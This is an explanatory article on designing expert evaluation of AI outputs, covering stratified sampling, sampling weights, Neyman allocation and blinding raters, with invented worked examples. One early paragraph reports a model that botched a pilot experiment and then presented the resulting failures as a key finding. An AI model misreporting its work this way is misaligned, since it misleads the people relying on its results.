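# Designing expert human evaluation of AI model outputs: stratified sampling, blinded rating and rater reliability

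## What is expert scoring of model outputs for, and what can go wrong with it?

Expert scoring measures AI models by having people with professional knowledge of a subject grade a sample of the models' outputs. For example, physicians grade answers to medical questions, lawyers grade contract advice, and security specialists judge whether a response would help an attacker. An *item* is one model output together with the prompt or conversation it answers, and a *rater* is a person who scores items. The *pool* is all the outputs that the study's conclusions are meant to cover, and it is usually far too large for experts to read. Many studies also use an *automated judge*, a language model or program that scores outputs without a person.

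Some teams run expert scoring studies to find out how often a model fails, for instance what share of its answers contain a dangerous error. Others want to know which of several models does better. Others already have automated scores for the whole pool and want to know how far to trust them. These three aims need different study designs, even though the expert's task is much the same in each. A sample that suits one aim can be close to useless for another.

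### Why experts still do the scoring

Benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and usually automatic marking, are much cheaper than experts, but they can lead to different conclusions about a model. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's own benchmark index.

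*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The score is the share of rubric items that an output met, where the rubric lists the requirements for a human employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. A score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. Earlier models from the same two companies had led Epoch's earlier round in October.

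Averages from so few tasks are imprecise, though. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described the October round as 11 tasks in five areas, with one attempt per task. If every task counts equally, changing one result from complete failure to complete success raises a model's average by nine points. A couple of lucky or unlucky attempts could have hidden a real difference between the two leaders.

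The faults the graders found are better evidence for using experts. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who had never run such an experiment might well have found the write-up convincing.

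A review of the field, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), makes the same case for medicine, where non-experts cannot reliably spot subtle but dangerous errors. But experts may not always be the right raters. Users, for example, can probably judge better than physicians whether they find a chatbot helpful.

The obvious alternative to expert scoring is an automated judge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at the US research organization RAND measured how close five automated grading methods came to expert scores. They tested the methods on school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to specialized biology questions, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The simplest method, putting the whole rubric into one prompt and asking for a score, did best. It cut the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage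 points compared with baseline judges. In several cases it matched or beat non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

That last result supports replacing only the people in the comparison with automated judges. They were three administrative assistants, who graded essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology, who graded the biology answers. The result doesn't support replacing the doctoral-level biologists, whose scores were the standard everyone else was measured against. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to validate automated judges against domain experts before using them. The judges they tested were old by the standards of late 2026 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their smaller versions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Current models would probably come closer to the experts, but measuring how much closer requires more expert scores.

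Experts can also contribute without reading every output. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a method in which experts write the grading guidance and a panel of language models applies it. This saves experts a lot of time, but someone still has to check that the panel applies the guidance as an expert would.

Experts still make mistakes. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses the term "imperfect gold standard" for the problem that people check everything else against human scores, which themselves contain errors. A study has to plan for error in expert scores, as it would for any other measurement.

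### An invented pool

All calculations from here on use one invented example. Four models have produced 10,000 responses. An automated judge has given each response a *severity level*, which grades how harmful it is from 0 (none) to 3 (severe).

| Severity level from the judge (invented data) | Responses | Share of pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,800 | 88% |
| 1 | 800 | 8% |
| 2 | 300 | 3% |
| 3 | 100 | 1% |

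The study can use three experts and collect about 600 ratings in total, where a rating is one expert's score for one item. These ratings could cover 600 items with one score each, 200 items scored by all three experts, or some mixture.

The 600 ratings cover only a small part of the invented pool of 10,000 because expert time is limited. RAND's research assistants took about four hours over 48 biology items, or about five minutes per item. At that pace, 600 ratings take 50 hours, and rating everything in the pool once would take more than 830.

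### Random error and bias

Suppose for now that the judge is right about every response, so 1,200 of the 10,000, or 12%, involve some harm. The experts, who don't know this, score 600 responses drawn at random and find harm in perhaps 11%. Another draw might have given 13.5%. This scatter around the true value, which is due to chance and has no particular direction, is called *random error*.

*Variance* measures the scatter. It is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. For a yes-or-no outcome with a true share p, the variance of a single item is p × (1 − p), which here is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. Averaging over n randomly drawn items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far an estimate typically lands from the truth when chance is the only thing at work. For the invented pool:

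standard error = √(0.1056 / 600) = 0.0133, or 1.3 percentage points

(The formula treats the pool as endless. Allowing for its real size lowers the figure from 1.33 to 1.29 points.)

A *95% confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the sample showed harm in exactly 12% of items, the interval would run from 9.4% to 14.6%. The 95% means that if the experts drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true share. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

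Some published ranges are narrower than this. Epoch AI plots its benchmark results with one standard error on either side, a range that contains the true value only about two times in three. It reported one model's mean score over 16 runs as 0.55 ± 0.03. Other published scores for that model differed, and Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings, which can include the wording of the prompt. Another hundred runs with the same settings would have reduced the 0.03 but not removed that difference.

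An error of this second kind is called *bias*. It pushes results in one direction and does not shrink as the sample grows, and standard errors do not measure it. In an analysis of benchmark scores, Epoch AI listed possible systematic biases in its own method among the things its figures would not capture.

Bias can do more damage than a small sample. Suppose the experts rating the invented pool miss one harmful response in four and never flag a harmless one. Their estimates will then center on 9% instead of the true 12%. A typical sample of 600 gives a 95% interval from 6.7% to 11.3%, which excludes the true rate. Rating 2,400 responses costs four times as much and only narrows the interval around the wrong rate, to between 7.9% and 10.1%.

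### What each aim asks of the design

This problem most affects estimates of how often a model fails, because the failure rate is itself the result. Any harm the raters overlook lowers the estimated rate. The sample also has to represent the pool, and estimating a rate for each model separately leaves few ratings for each. With 150 items per model, each scored once, a 12% failure rate has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about five points either way.

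Raters who are uniformly too lenient can still rank models correctly, even though they underestimate each model's failure rate. If one model fails 12% of the time and another 16%, experts who overlook a quarter of the failures in both will report 9% and 12%. The gap shrinks from four points to three, but the ranking is right. The ranking is reliable only if the experts overlook the same share of failures for each model, so it is better for every rater to score outputs from every model, preferably in answer to the same prompts. If one expert scores only the first model and a colleague scores only the second, the gap may reflect a difference between the experts rather than between the models.

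Comparisons between models are less precise, however, because the difference includes sampling error from both models' estimates. With separate random samples of 150 items per model, the difference between 12% and 16% has a standard error of 4 points, as large as the difference itself. A study of that size would usually fail to detect a difference that small.

When the purpose is to check the automated judge, the experts' scores matter only in comparison with the judge's scores for the same items, and the study must measure how well the two match at every severity level. A simple random sample of 600 responses would include about six that the judge rated as severity 3, which is too few to show much about how the judge handles severe cases.

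Sending the experts only the responses that the judge flagged would be a mistake, because they would see none of the severe cases that the judge had rated as severity 0. If just 1% of the 8,800 responses with that rating were severely harmful, that would be 88 cases, nearly as many as the 100 severe cases the judge found.

*Stratified sampling*, which draws a set number of items from each group, can supply enough items at every severity level, but the sample no longer resembles the pool. If the experts scored 150 items from each level and agreed with the judge on all of them, harm would appear in 75% of the sample, compared with 12% of the pool. Reporting the unweighted average as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of about six. Weighting the items can correct this if the team recorded how it drew them.

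### Items, raters and what the raters knew

Errors get into expert scores by three routes: which items the study drew, who rated them, and what the raters knew at the time.

Sampling adds random error even when everyone does the job properly. It adds bias when something other than chance decides what is included. Epoch, for example, removed a basic chart-making task from its October set because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That makes sense if the purpose is to track what models still cannot do, but it means the 65% in Hong and colleagues applies to tasks that remained difficult. A score for Epoch's work as a whole might have been higher. A researcher who picks responses that look interesting introduces the same kind of bias, usually without recording how they were chosen.

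Raters differ in strictness, and one rater's scoring can vary from day to day, so results depend on how a study assigns raters. In RAND's material, three doctoral-level biologists scored every biology answer, and the study averaged their scores. For the DNA-ordering logs, only one of three biologists scored each log. If one of them was stricter than the others, the agents whose logs that person read would look worse, and readers could not tell why from the scores alone. Kappa and the intraclass correlation coefficient, the usual measures of agreement between raters, need at least some items with more than one score.

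In the same study, three people scored each response to a harmful request from 0 to 1, and Dev and colleagues added the scores to get a scale from 0 to 3. They read the middle values as partial successes in getting a model to misbehave. That reading may often be right, but a total of 2 can also mean that two people saw plain misbehavior and the third saw none. A study that uses one number for both harm and disagreement cannot easily separate them later. In the invented pool, by contrast, severity 2 is a grade of harm.

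What raters know about a response before they read it can bias their scores. An expert who first sees "severity 3" from the automated judge is likely to go looking for the harm, and one who knows which company built the model may have expectations about it. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists exposure to model suggestions among the things that can alter how raters behave. Seeing the judge's scores is most damaging when the experts are supposed to check the judge, because some of their agreement with it then comes from having seen its scores. Keeping such information from raters, known as blinding, takes little effort if the team arranges it before scoring starts. Once the experts have seen the judge's scores, there is no good way to tell from the ratings how much those scores influenced them.

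## Which outputs should the experts score?

A simple random sample, which gives every item in the pool the same chance of selection, works badly when the outputs that matter most are rare. In the invented study, the budget of 600 ratings is enough for all three experts to score the same 192 items, with a few ratings left over for practice. A random sample of 192 items from the pool of 10,000 would include about two responses that the judge rated as severity 3. The chance of getting none is 0.99¹⁹², or about 0.15. To find 48 such responses this way, the experts would have to read about 4,800.

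A harm that is rare in a test can still be important. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs which are rare for a "safe" model would often still occur at the scale of real use. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a service that gives a million answers a day will give about 100 harmful ones daily.

### Drawing a stratified sample

Stratified sampling avoids this problem by fixing in advance how many items to draw from each part of the pool. A *stratum* is a group of items that the team defines before the draw, and a *cell* is a stratum defined by two features, such as model and severity level. The invented pool has four models and four severity levels, so it has 16 cells.

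The team then decides how many items to take from each cell. Splitting 192 items evenly gives 12 per cell. A program draws the items at random, and the team records the random seed, the starting number that lets someone else repeat the draw exactly.

Some cells will hold fewer than 12 items. The experts then score everything in the cell, and the spare places go elsewhere. Suppose the 100 severity 3 responses split between the models like this:

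| Model (invented data) | Severity 3 responses | Drawn | Sampling weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 16 | 3.125 |
| B | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 1 |

Model D has only eight such responses, so its four spare places go to model A. The *sampling weight* in the last column is the number of pool items that each sampled item represents, calculated as the size of the cell divided by the number drawn from it. The weights of all 48 sampled items add up to 100, the number of items in the pool, which is a quick check on the records.

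Small cells are common. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a sample with 32 cells and a quota of seven items each. Full quotas would have given 224 items, but the sample had 173, presumably because many cells had fewer than seven items available.

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study from outside AI evaluation, provides a good example of the record to keep. Rafe and Das used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in Texas police reports of car crashes, then had people check a sample of its decisions. The sample came mostly from reports that a keyword search had flagged. It included 25 of the 1,467 to which the model gave a low probability, 100 of the 5,081 with a high probability, and 60 of the 292 in between. A table lists each group's size, the number drawn and the resulting weight (58.7, 50.8 and 4.9). The sample also included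 every report in two small groups from outside the flagged reports, so those reports have a weight of 1.

Rafe and Das deliberately and heavily oversampled the ambiguous reports, because errors are most likely there. This was safe because the ambiguous reports formed a stratum of known size, and they sampled at random within it. When someone instead reads through the pool and hand-picks the most telling cases, each item's chance of selection is unknown, so the items have no sampling weights and can't represent any others.

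Hand-picked or deliberately difficult items are still useful for training raters or probing a known weakness of the judge, but they need to be kept out of the estimates. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of language models used for risk prediction, checked its judge on two samples. Before any judge output existed, the researchers chose a core sample of 105 responses that covered every prompt condition and subject area for each of five models. They also collected a challenge sample and reported its results separately.

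*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long real-world conversations, makes a similar division. One of its samples contains 1,227 user messages drawn without regard to whether answering them required memory of earlier conversations. Another is enriched with messages that do require it. *RealCompanion* never calculates a rate from the two combined, because that rate would describe neither ordinary traffic nor the enriched group.

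### Severity from the judge or from the prompt

A team can define severity by the automated judge's grade of each response, as in the invented pool, or by grading the prompts before any model answers them, for example on a scale from harmless questions to requests for dangerous instructions.

Severity built into the prompts doesn't depend on a judge, and it is the same for every model, so it suits comparisons between models on matching tasks. But a dangerous request often gets a harmless refusal. *Lumen-bench* (2026) put harmful requests to 30 models that could operate software tools, with about 6,480 trials per model. By the judge's count, Claude Haiku 4.5 took a harmful action in none of its trials, and Qwen3-14B did so in 46%. Experts who read Claude Haiku 4.5's responses to the most dangerous prompts would have spent their time on refusals.

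The judge grades what the model actually wrote, so its grades usually separate harmful from harmless outputs much better. The judge's mistakes make the strata less useful, but they don't bias the estimate, because the team uses the grades only to sort the pool and relies on the experts for the scores. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an even less trustworthy signal, the confidence that models report in their own answers. That confidence was often far too high, but when the researchers sorted answers by it, drew at random within each group and weighted the results, the accuracy estimates had almost no bias over 5,000 simulated samples.

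Each item must keep the stratum it was drawn from, even if rerunning the judge halfway through a study changes some items' grades. Otherwise the weights will no longer match the probabilities with which the items were sampled. *RealCompanion* stores the original group of every item and, by design, never recomputes it.

For the invented study, the judge's grades are the better choice because the team wants to find harm and check the judge. Combining them with three grades of prompt severity would turn 16 cells into 48, with only four items in each.

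### Why the experts must read outputs that the judge rated safe

So far we have assumed in the invented example that the judge is right. Suppose instead that the experts, if they could read the whole pool, would find harm in 1% of the severity 0 responses, 10% at severity 1, 70% at severity 2 and 95% at severity 3.

| Severity level from the judge (invented data) | Responses | Harmful according to experts | Harmful responses |
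|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,800 | 1% | 88 |
| 1 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| 2 | 300 | 70% | 210 |
| 3 | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 4.73% | 473 |

The judge flagged 12% of responses as harmful, but the true rate is 4.73%. Most of its severity 1 grades were false alarms. It also rated 88 harmful responses as safe, nearly a fifth of all the harmful ones.

Checking mainly the suspicious outputs hides errors among the others, a problem Choi and colleagues call *verification bias*. They also give a way to calculate how little checking only the flagged outputs establishes by itself. Suppose the experts read all 1,200 flagged responses and none of the 8,800 others, and find 385 harmful ones. The overall harm rate would be 3.85% if every unread response were harmless and 91.85% if every one were harmful. The expert scores alone are compatible with anything in between. The only reason to reject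 even the upper figure is trust in the judge, which the study was supposed to test.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* used a judge to decide, among other tasks, whether responses described something faithfully. The judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of the 105 core responses but missed all three inaccuracies they found, because it labeled every response as faithful. A sample of only the responses it flagged as unfaithful would have been empty.

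### Weighting the scores

The *weighted mean* turns the scores from a stratified sample into a rate for the whole pool. It takes the harm rate that the experts found in each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's share of the pool and adds up the results:

estimated harm rate = W₀p₀ + W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃

Here W is a stratum's share of the pool and p is the share of its sampled items that the experts found harmful. Suppose the experts score 48 items from each severity level and find 1, 5, 34 and 46 harmful ones (invented data):

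0.88 × 1/48 + 0.08 × 5/48 + 0.03 × 34/48 + 0.01 × 46/48 = 0.0575, or 5.75%

The unweighted share is 86 of 192, or 45%. Adding up the sampling weights of the harmful items and dividing by 10,000 gives the same 5.75%.

*Lumen-bench* did this with real data. Its judge had sorted 16,822 responses into four classes, two of which counted as harmful. One of its researchers relabeled 83 responses, 13 to 25 from each class, without knowing which model had produced them, and found 48% of the sample harmful. After weighting, the estimate for all 16,822 responses was 82.5%, compared with the judge's 94.8%.

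The 95% interval around that estimate runs from 69% to 93%. Most of that width comes from how the sample was divided. The judge had classed 14,499 responses, or 86% of the total, as ones in which the model complied, but the sample contained only 24 of these, so each represented about 604 responses. The researcher found three of the 24 harmless, and those three labels account for nearly 11 of the 12 points between the judge's figure and the weighted one. All 83 responses in the sample were in Portuguese, so the estimate also depends on the judge erring in the same way in other languages.

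The invented study has the same weakness. Each of its 48 severity 0 items represents 183 responses. A single harmful item among them adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate, so if the experts had found none, the result would have been 3.9% instead of 5.75%. With a true rate of 1% in that stratum, they will find none about 62% of the time. The usual formula then estimates the stratum's variance as zero and gives a 95% interval from 3.1% to 4.7%, which just misses the true 4.73%.

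A team in this position should not report that interval. If the experts find no harm in 48 items, the harm rate in the stratum could still be about 6%, which would be some 530 harmful responses. It is better to draw more severity 0 items in the first place.

### How to divide the items between strata

The *variance* of the weighted mean shows what each stratum contributes to the random error. For every stratum the team squares its share of the pool, multiplies by the variance of a single item in the stratum and divides by the number of items drawn:

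variance = sum over strata of W² × p(1 − p) / n

(The full formula also multiplies each term by 1 − n/N, where N is the stratum's size, because items already read add no uncertainty. In the table below, that would lower the standard errors for the overall harm rate by only about 0.01 points, and those for the rate within level 2 by roughly half a point at most.)

Three standard methods set how many outputs to sample from each stratum. *Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the pool. *Equal allocation* takes the same number from every stratum. *Neyman allocation* makes each stratum's number proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, so strata that are larger or whose outcome varies more get more items. For a fixed total sample size, Neyman allocation minimizes the variance of the weighted mean.

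In the invented pool, the standard deviations for severity levels 0 to 3 are 0.099, 0.300, 0.458 and 0.218. Multiplying each by its stratum size gives about 876, 240, 137 and 22, which total 1,275. Severity 0 therefore gets 876/1,275 of the 192 items, or 132.

| Design (invented data) | Items from levels 0, 1, 2, 3 | Standard error, overall harm rate | Standard error, harm rate within level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
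| Simple random | about 169, 15, 6, 2 | 1.53 points | about 19 points |
| Proportional | 169, 15, 6, 2 | 1.09 points | 19 points |
| Equal | 48, 48, 48, 48 | 1.33 points | 6.6 points |
| Neyman | 132, 36, 21, 3 | 0.92 points | 10 points |

Proportional allocation estimates the harm rate more precisely than simple random sampling, even though the two have the same average mix. A simple random sample might by chance contain ten severity 2 responses or only two, which moves the estimated harm rate up or down. Fixing the number of responses from each level removes this source of error, which here is about half of the total variance because harm rates differ so much between the levels.

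The size of this gain depends on how well the strata predict the experts' scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured it by simulating many samples from collections of model outputs that already had every human score, then comparing each sample's estimate with the result from the full collection. In eight comparisons based on human preferences between responses, samples that ignored the judge's scores had a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the full result) 7% to 62% higher than proportional samples from ten bands of judge scores. Shuffling the judge's scores at random removed the advantage.

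*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found smaller benefits with strata based on how uncertain a small model was about each question. Compared with simple random sampling, proportional allocation reduced squared error by about 9%, and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%.

To use Neyman allocation, the team has to guess how much the expert scores vary within each stratum before the experts have scored anything. If it guesses too low for one stratum, it draws too few items there, which can make the overall estimate less precise. Suppose the invented team trusts the judge and assumes that only 0.1% of severity 0 responses are harmful, when the truth is 1%. It then draws 79 items from that level instead of 132, and the standard error rises from 0.92 to 1.06 points, still slightly better than proportional allocation. If it assumes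 0.01%, it draws only 35 items and the standard error is 1.52 points, practically the same as with simple random sampling.

Liu and colleagues observed this on real data from 19 question-answering systems, where people had checked whether each answer's cited evidence supported it. They used the judge's confidence to approximate Neyman allocation. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for six, by up to 71.7%.

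In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top band as almost certainly supported, so the rule allocated five items to that band instead of 25. People found only 77% of those answers supported. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before calculating the allocation reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation, which seems right for a team that mainly wants the overall rate and has no earlier data.

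A pilot, in which the experts first score a few items from each stratum, can replace the guess, but it has to be large enough. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can make an estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than equal allocation. In the invented pool, for example, a pilot of ten severity 0 items would usually contain no harm, so the level would seem to need no further scoring. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) protects its allocation procedure by setting a minimum number of items per stratum and a lower limit on the variance that the procedure may assume.

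Before the main scoring starts, the team also has to decide how many outputs to take from each stratum. *CleanScore* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing benchmarks, allows allocation by variance only if the researchers fix it using pilot data, not the final results. Adding items wherever the early results look interesting would make the sample depend on the scores.

(Teams that plan to combine expert and automated scores may also want fewer expert ratings where the judge predicts the experts well, as *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes.)

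### What equal allocation costs

Equal allocation is a natural way to check the judge at every severity level. In a typical case, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the judge sorted about 143,616 claims that models made about users into four classes, from well grounded to fabricated. A human annotator then checked 100 claims from each class, regardless of class size.

In the invented pool, sampling 48 items per severity level instead of using proportional allocation reduces the standard error of the severity 2 harm rate from 19 points to 6.6 and provides 48 severity 3 responses instead of two. The standard error of the overall rate rises from 1.09 to 1.33 points, but this is a good trade for a study of the judge.

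A common rule of thumb makes the trade look much worse. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a formula for the *design effect*, the factor by which a sampling design changes the variance of an estimate compared with simple random sampling:

design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

The sums run over all n sampled items. If all weights are equal, the result is 1. For 48 items per level in the invented pool, it is 3.1. This suggests that the 192 items give an estimate only as precise as about 61 randomly drawn ones would, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The actual standard error is 1.33 points, which is lower than the 1.53 points for simple random sampling. The true design effect is therefore about 0.75, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 256 random items.

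The formula is wrong here because it assumes the outcome varies equally in every stratum. In this pool, the items at severity 0 have the largest weights, but 99% of them are harmless, so those weights multiply a small variance. This happens whenever the strata predict the outcome well and the large stratum is nearly uniform. Kish's figure is more appropriate when the weights have little to do with what the experts are scoring, for example if the team reuses the sample to ask how clearly the responses are written.

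Equal allocation can give a much less accurate estimate than not stratifying at all, though. Choi and colleagues simulated samples of 200 answers to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under an ideal Neyman allocation. With the model's accuracy at 80.5%, simple random sampling would have had a standard error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did worse because most answers fell into a few large groups, and it took too few items from them.

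A team can calculate all this for its own pool before the experts score any outputs. It needs the stratum sizes and a rough guess at the harm rate in each, and it should try several guesses for the largest stratum.

One compromise between the allocations is to sample each stratum in proportion to the square root of its size, which requires no guess about variance. In the invented pool, this gives 121, 36, 22 and 13 items and a standard error of 0.94 points, almost as good as Neyman allocation and with 13 severity 3 responses instead of three. That is partly luck, because the harm rates in this pool happen to suit it. But a design like this would suit a team that wants both an overall rate and some information about severe cases.

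Whichever allocation the team chooses, it should be careful with figures calculated from the unweighted sample. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* doesn't report its judge's overall accuracy on the stratified sample, because that number would mostly reflect how many items the researchers took from each class. It instead reports how often each type of verdict was correct, which the sampling doesn't distort. Kappa and the intraclass correlation coefficient also change with the mix of items.

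### How two 2026 studies chose their outputs

Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026, *SteuerLLM*) built a language model for German tax law and tested it and 16 others on 115 university exam questions. They divided the reference solutions into 752 legal statements, each worth a set number of points, and had GPT-4o grade every answer one statement at a time. Three people with a background in tax law then checked a sample of GPT-4o's grades.

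The researchers drew that sample in two steps. For each of four models, they ranked the questions by the model's score, split them into low, medium and high thirds, and drew questions at random from each third with a fixed seed. Within those questions, they preferred statements to which GPT-4o had given between 5% and 95% of the points, and added statements outside that range only when they needed them to reach the intended number. This gave them 101 statements from 28 questions. All three experts graded 20 of these, and the researchers divided the rest among them.

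The draw by thirds is sound, and it ensured that the experts saw weak, middling and strong answers. The preference for partial credit is harder to defend. It concentrates expert time on borderline cases, where a grader's judgment matters most. But the four models earned only between 9% and 39% of the available points, so many statements must have received little or no credit. If GPT-4o wrongly refused credit to correct answers, the experts would rarely see those errors in this sample. The statements that received little or no credit are like the responses that the judge rated as severity 0 in the invented pool.

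Wind and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.72 between GPT-4o's grades and the average human grades, based on 59 statements with valid scores from both. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the statements in the same order.) This is good evidence of how well GPT-4o grades the borderline statements that dominate the sample, but weaker evidence of how well it grades the full set of answers. Including a fixed quota of statements with no credit, drawn at random and recorded with its weight, would have covered both with little extra work.

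In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) published a plan for testing whether language models treat Iraq's social, religious and regional groups fairly. They had not yet tested any models, but the plan is unusually explicit about what human scoring costs. They don't trust automated judges with questions that involve values, so they can't sort responses by a judge's grade. Instead, they vary the sensitivity of the prompts. The prompts that test for unequal refusals have three levels: harmless cultural questions, creative writing about a group, and direct civic questions.

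Writing prompts at different grades of sensitivity takes some discipline. When the researchers reviewed their first set, they found that all three pairs of refusal prompts had the same sensitivity and the same theme, an outsider asking about a community's internal disputes. They have since written 16 pairs, spread almost evenly over the three grades.

People will score different shares of the responses to different kinds of prompt:

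| Kind of prompt in *Qistas* | Prompts | Share that people score | Responses to score per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of words for documented events | 45 | all | 270 |
| Unequal refusals | 100 | 25% | 150 |
| Unequal quality of answers | 200 | 15% | 180 |

Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to have each model answer 100 prompts six times, three times in each of two runs. This produces 600 responses per model, or 7,200 for the planned maximum of 12 models. Two people score each response, for a total of 14,400 judgments, which they estimate would take about 576 hours at 25 judgments an hour. The 600 responses per model provide less information than responses to 600 different prompts would, because they include six answers to each prompt.

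The plan also lists what to cut, in order, if 576 hours is too much. If people score two answers per run instead of three for the word-choice prompts, the total falls to about 490 hours. Reducing the 15% share to 10%, once the raters agree well enough, brings it to 432, and testing 10 models instead of 12 brings it to 360. Alseelawi and Aljumaily set the budget for human scoring before they finalize the prompts, then cut the sample to fit.

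## What should be hidden from the raters?

Raters should not know which model wrote an item or what score the automated judge gave it. A model's name creates expectations about quality that can favor one model over another, so revealing it does the most harm when a study compares models. Seeing the judge's score before working out their own pulls experts toward the judge, which does the most harm when their ratings are used to check it. The invented study is meant to compare models and check the judge, so it should hide both the names and the judge's scores from its experts.

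### What a model's name does to the scores

Experts who are equally lenient toward every model can still rank the models correctly, but knowing the models' names is a likely cause of unequal leniency. In a hypothetical example, two models each produce harmful responses 16% of the time. The experts overlook a quarter of the harmful responses from the model they know nothing about and half of those from the model with a good reputation, so they report rates of 12% and 8%. Scoring more items would not correct this false gap and would make it look more certain.

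Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much people's ratings of a model depend on what they have been told about it. They recruited 162 US workers through Prolific, a website for online studies, and randomly assigned each one to one of six GPT and Claude models. Before starting, each participant read a description of a model from the same family, with its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read about the model they were about to use, a third about a stronger model and a third about a weaker one, so someone using GPT-3.5 might have believed it was GPT-5.

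Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a target picture, writing to an employer about a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use (from 1 to 5) and its intelligence (from 1 to 7).

| Average rating before using the model (Morabito and colleagues) | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
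|---|---|---|
| Description of a stronger model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate description | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Description of a weaker model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Most of the difference in perceived intelligence came from the unflattering descriptions. Participants who read a description of a stronger model gave only slightly higher ratings than those who read an accurate one, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

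Hands-on work narrowed the gap between the oversold and undersold groups, but the oversold group still gave higher ratings. If the ratings had reflected performance alone, that group should have given lower ones, because its participants had, on average, used weaker models. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst. The quality of the finished work did not predict how much participants' impressions changed, but whether the model had met their expectations predicted it well.

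GPT-5 scored the finished work, using instructions that did not mention the descriptions participants had read. Its scores rose with the model's real capability (p = 0.0006) and had no clear relationship with the descriptions (p = 0.276). Human raters also scored 54 submissions per task without knowing the model, the description or GPT-5's scores, but Morabito and colleagues used these ratings only to check GPT-5.

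That check doesn't rule out an effect of the descriptions on the work. GPT-5's scores correlated only 0.30 on average with the human consensus, and noisy scores make small effects hard to detect. The estimated effect of each step up in the description was 0.14 standard deviations, and the p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.38. The data are therefore consistent with either no effect or a modest one.

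The participants weren't experts, and they rated a model as a whole after chatting with it. An expert who scores a single text against a rubric has less room for general impressions, so the model's name probably affects those scores less. But when experts hold the conversations themselves, the name can change the conversations as well as the scores. On the letter task, oversold participants submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's wording as undersold participants did.

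Better evidence about trained assessors comes from medicine. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues systematically reviewed clinical trials that had both an assessor who knew which treatment each patient received and one who didn't. In 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes (2012), assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. In 16 trials with subjective ratings on a scale (2013), they exaggerated it by 68%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%.

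A much larger 2020 study, co-authored by Hróbjartsson, compared trials with blinded assessors to trials with unblinded ones and found no average difference. The earlier reviews deserve more weight on this point because they compared two assessments within the same trial, while separate trials differ in many other ways.

The evidence on AI labels is mixed. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, found that people considered health advice more credible and more worth following when it was labeled as coming from a human nurse rather than an AI source. But in a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, reported in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether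 they believed it came from an AI or a specialist.

Ben Shitrit et al. (2026), in *Real world human LLM interactions*, also found little sign that knowing a model's name affects ratings. Physicians put 25 clinical dilemmas to three models whose names they knew and rated the answers. The same physicians then rated answers without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. Median scores in the two stages were comparable (p = 0.90). This is a weak test of the effect, though, because the blinded stage always came second and included answers written by people.

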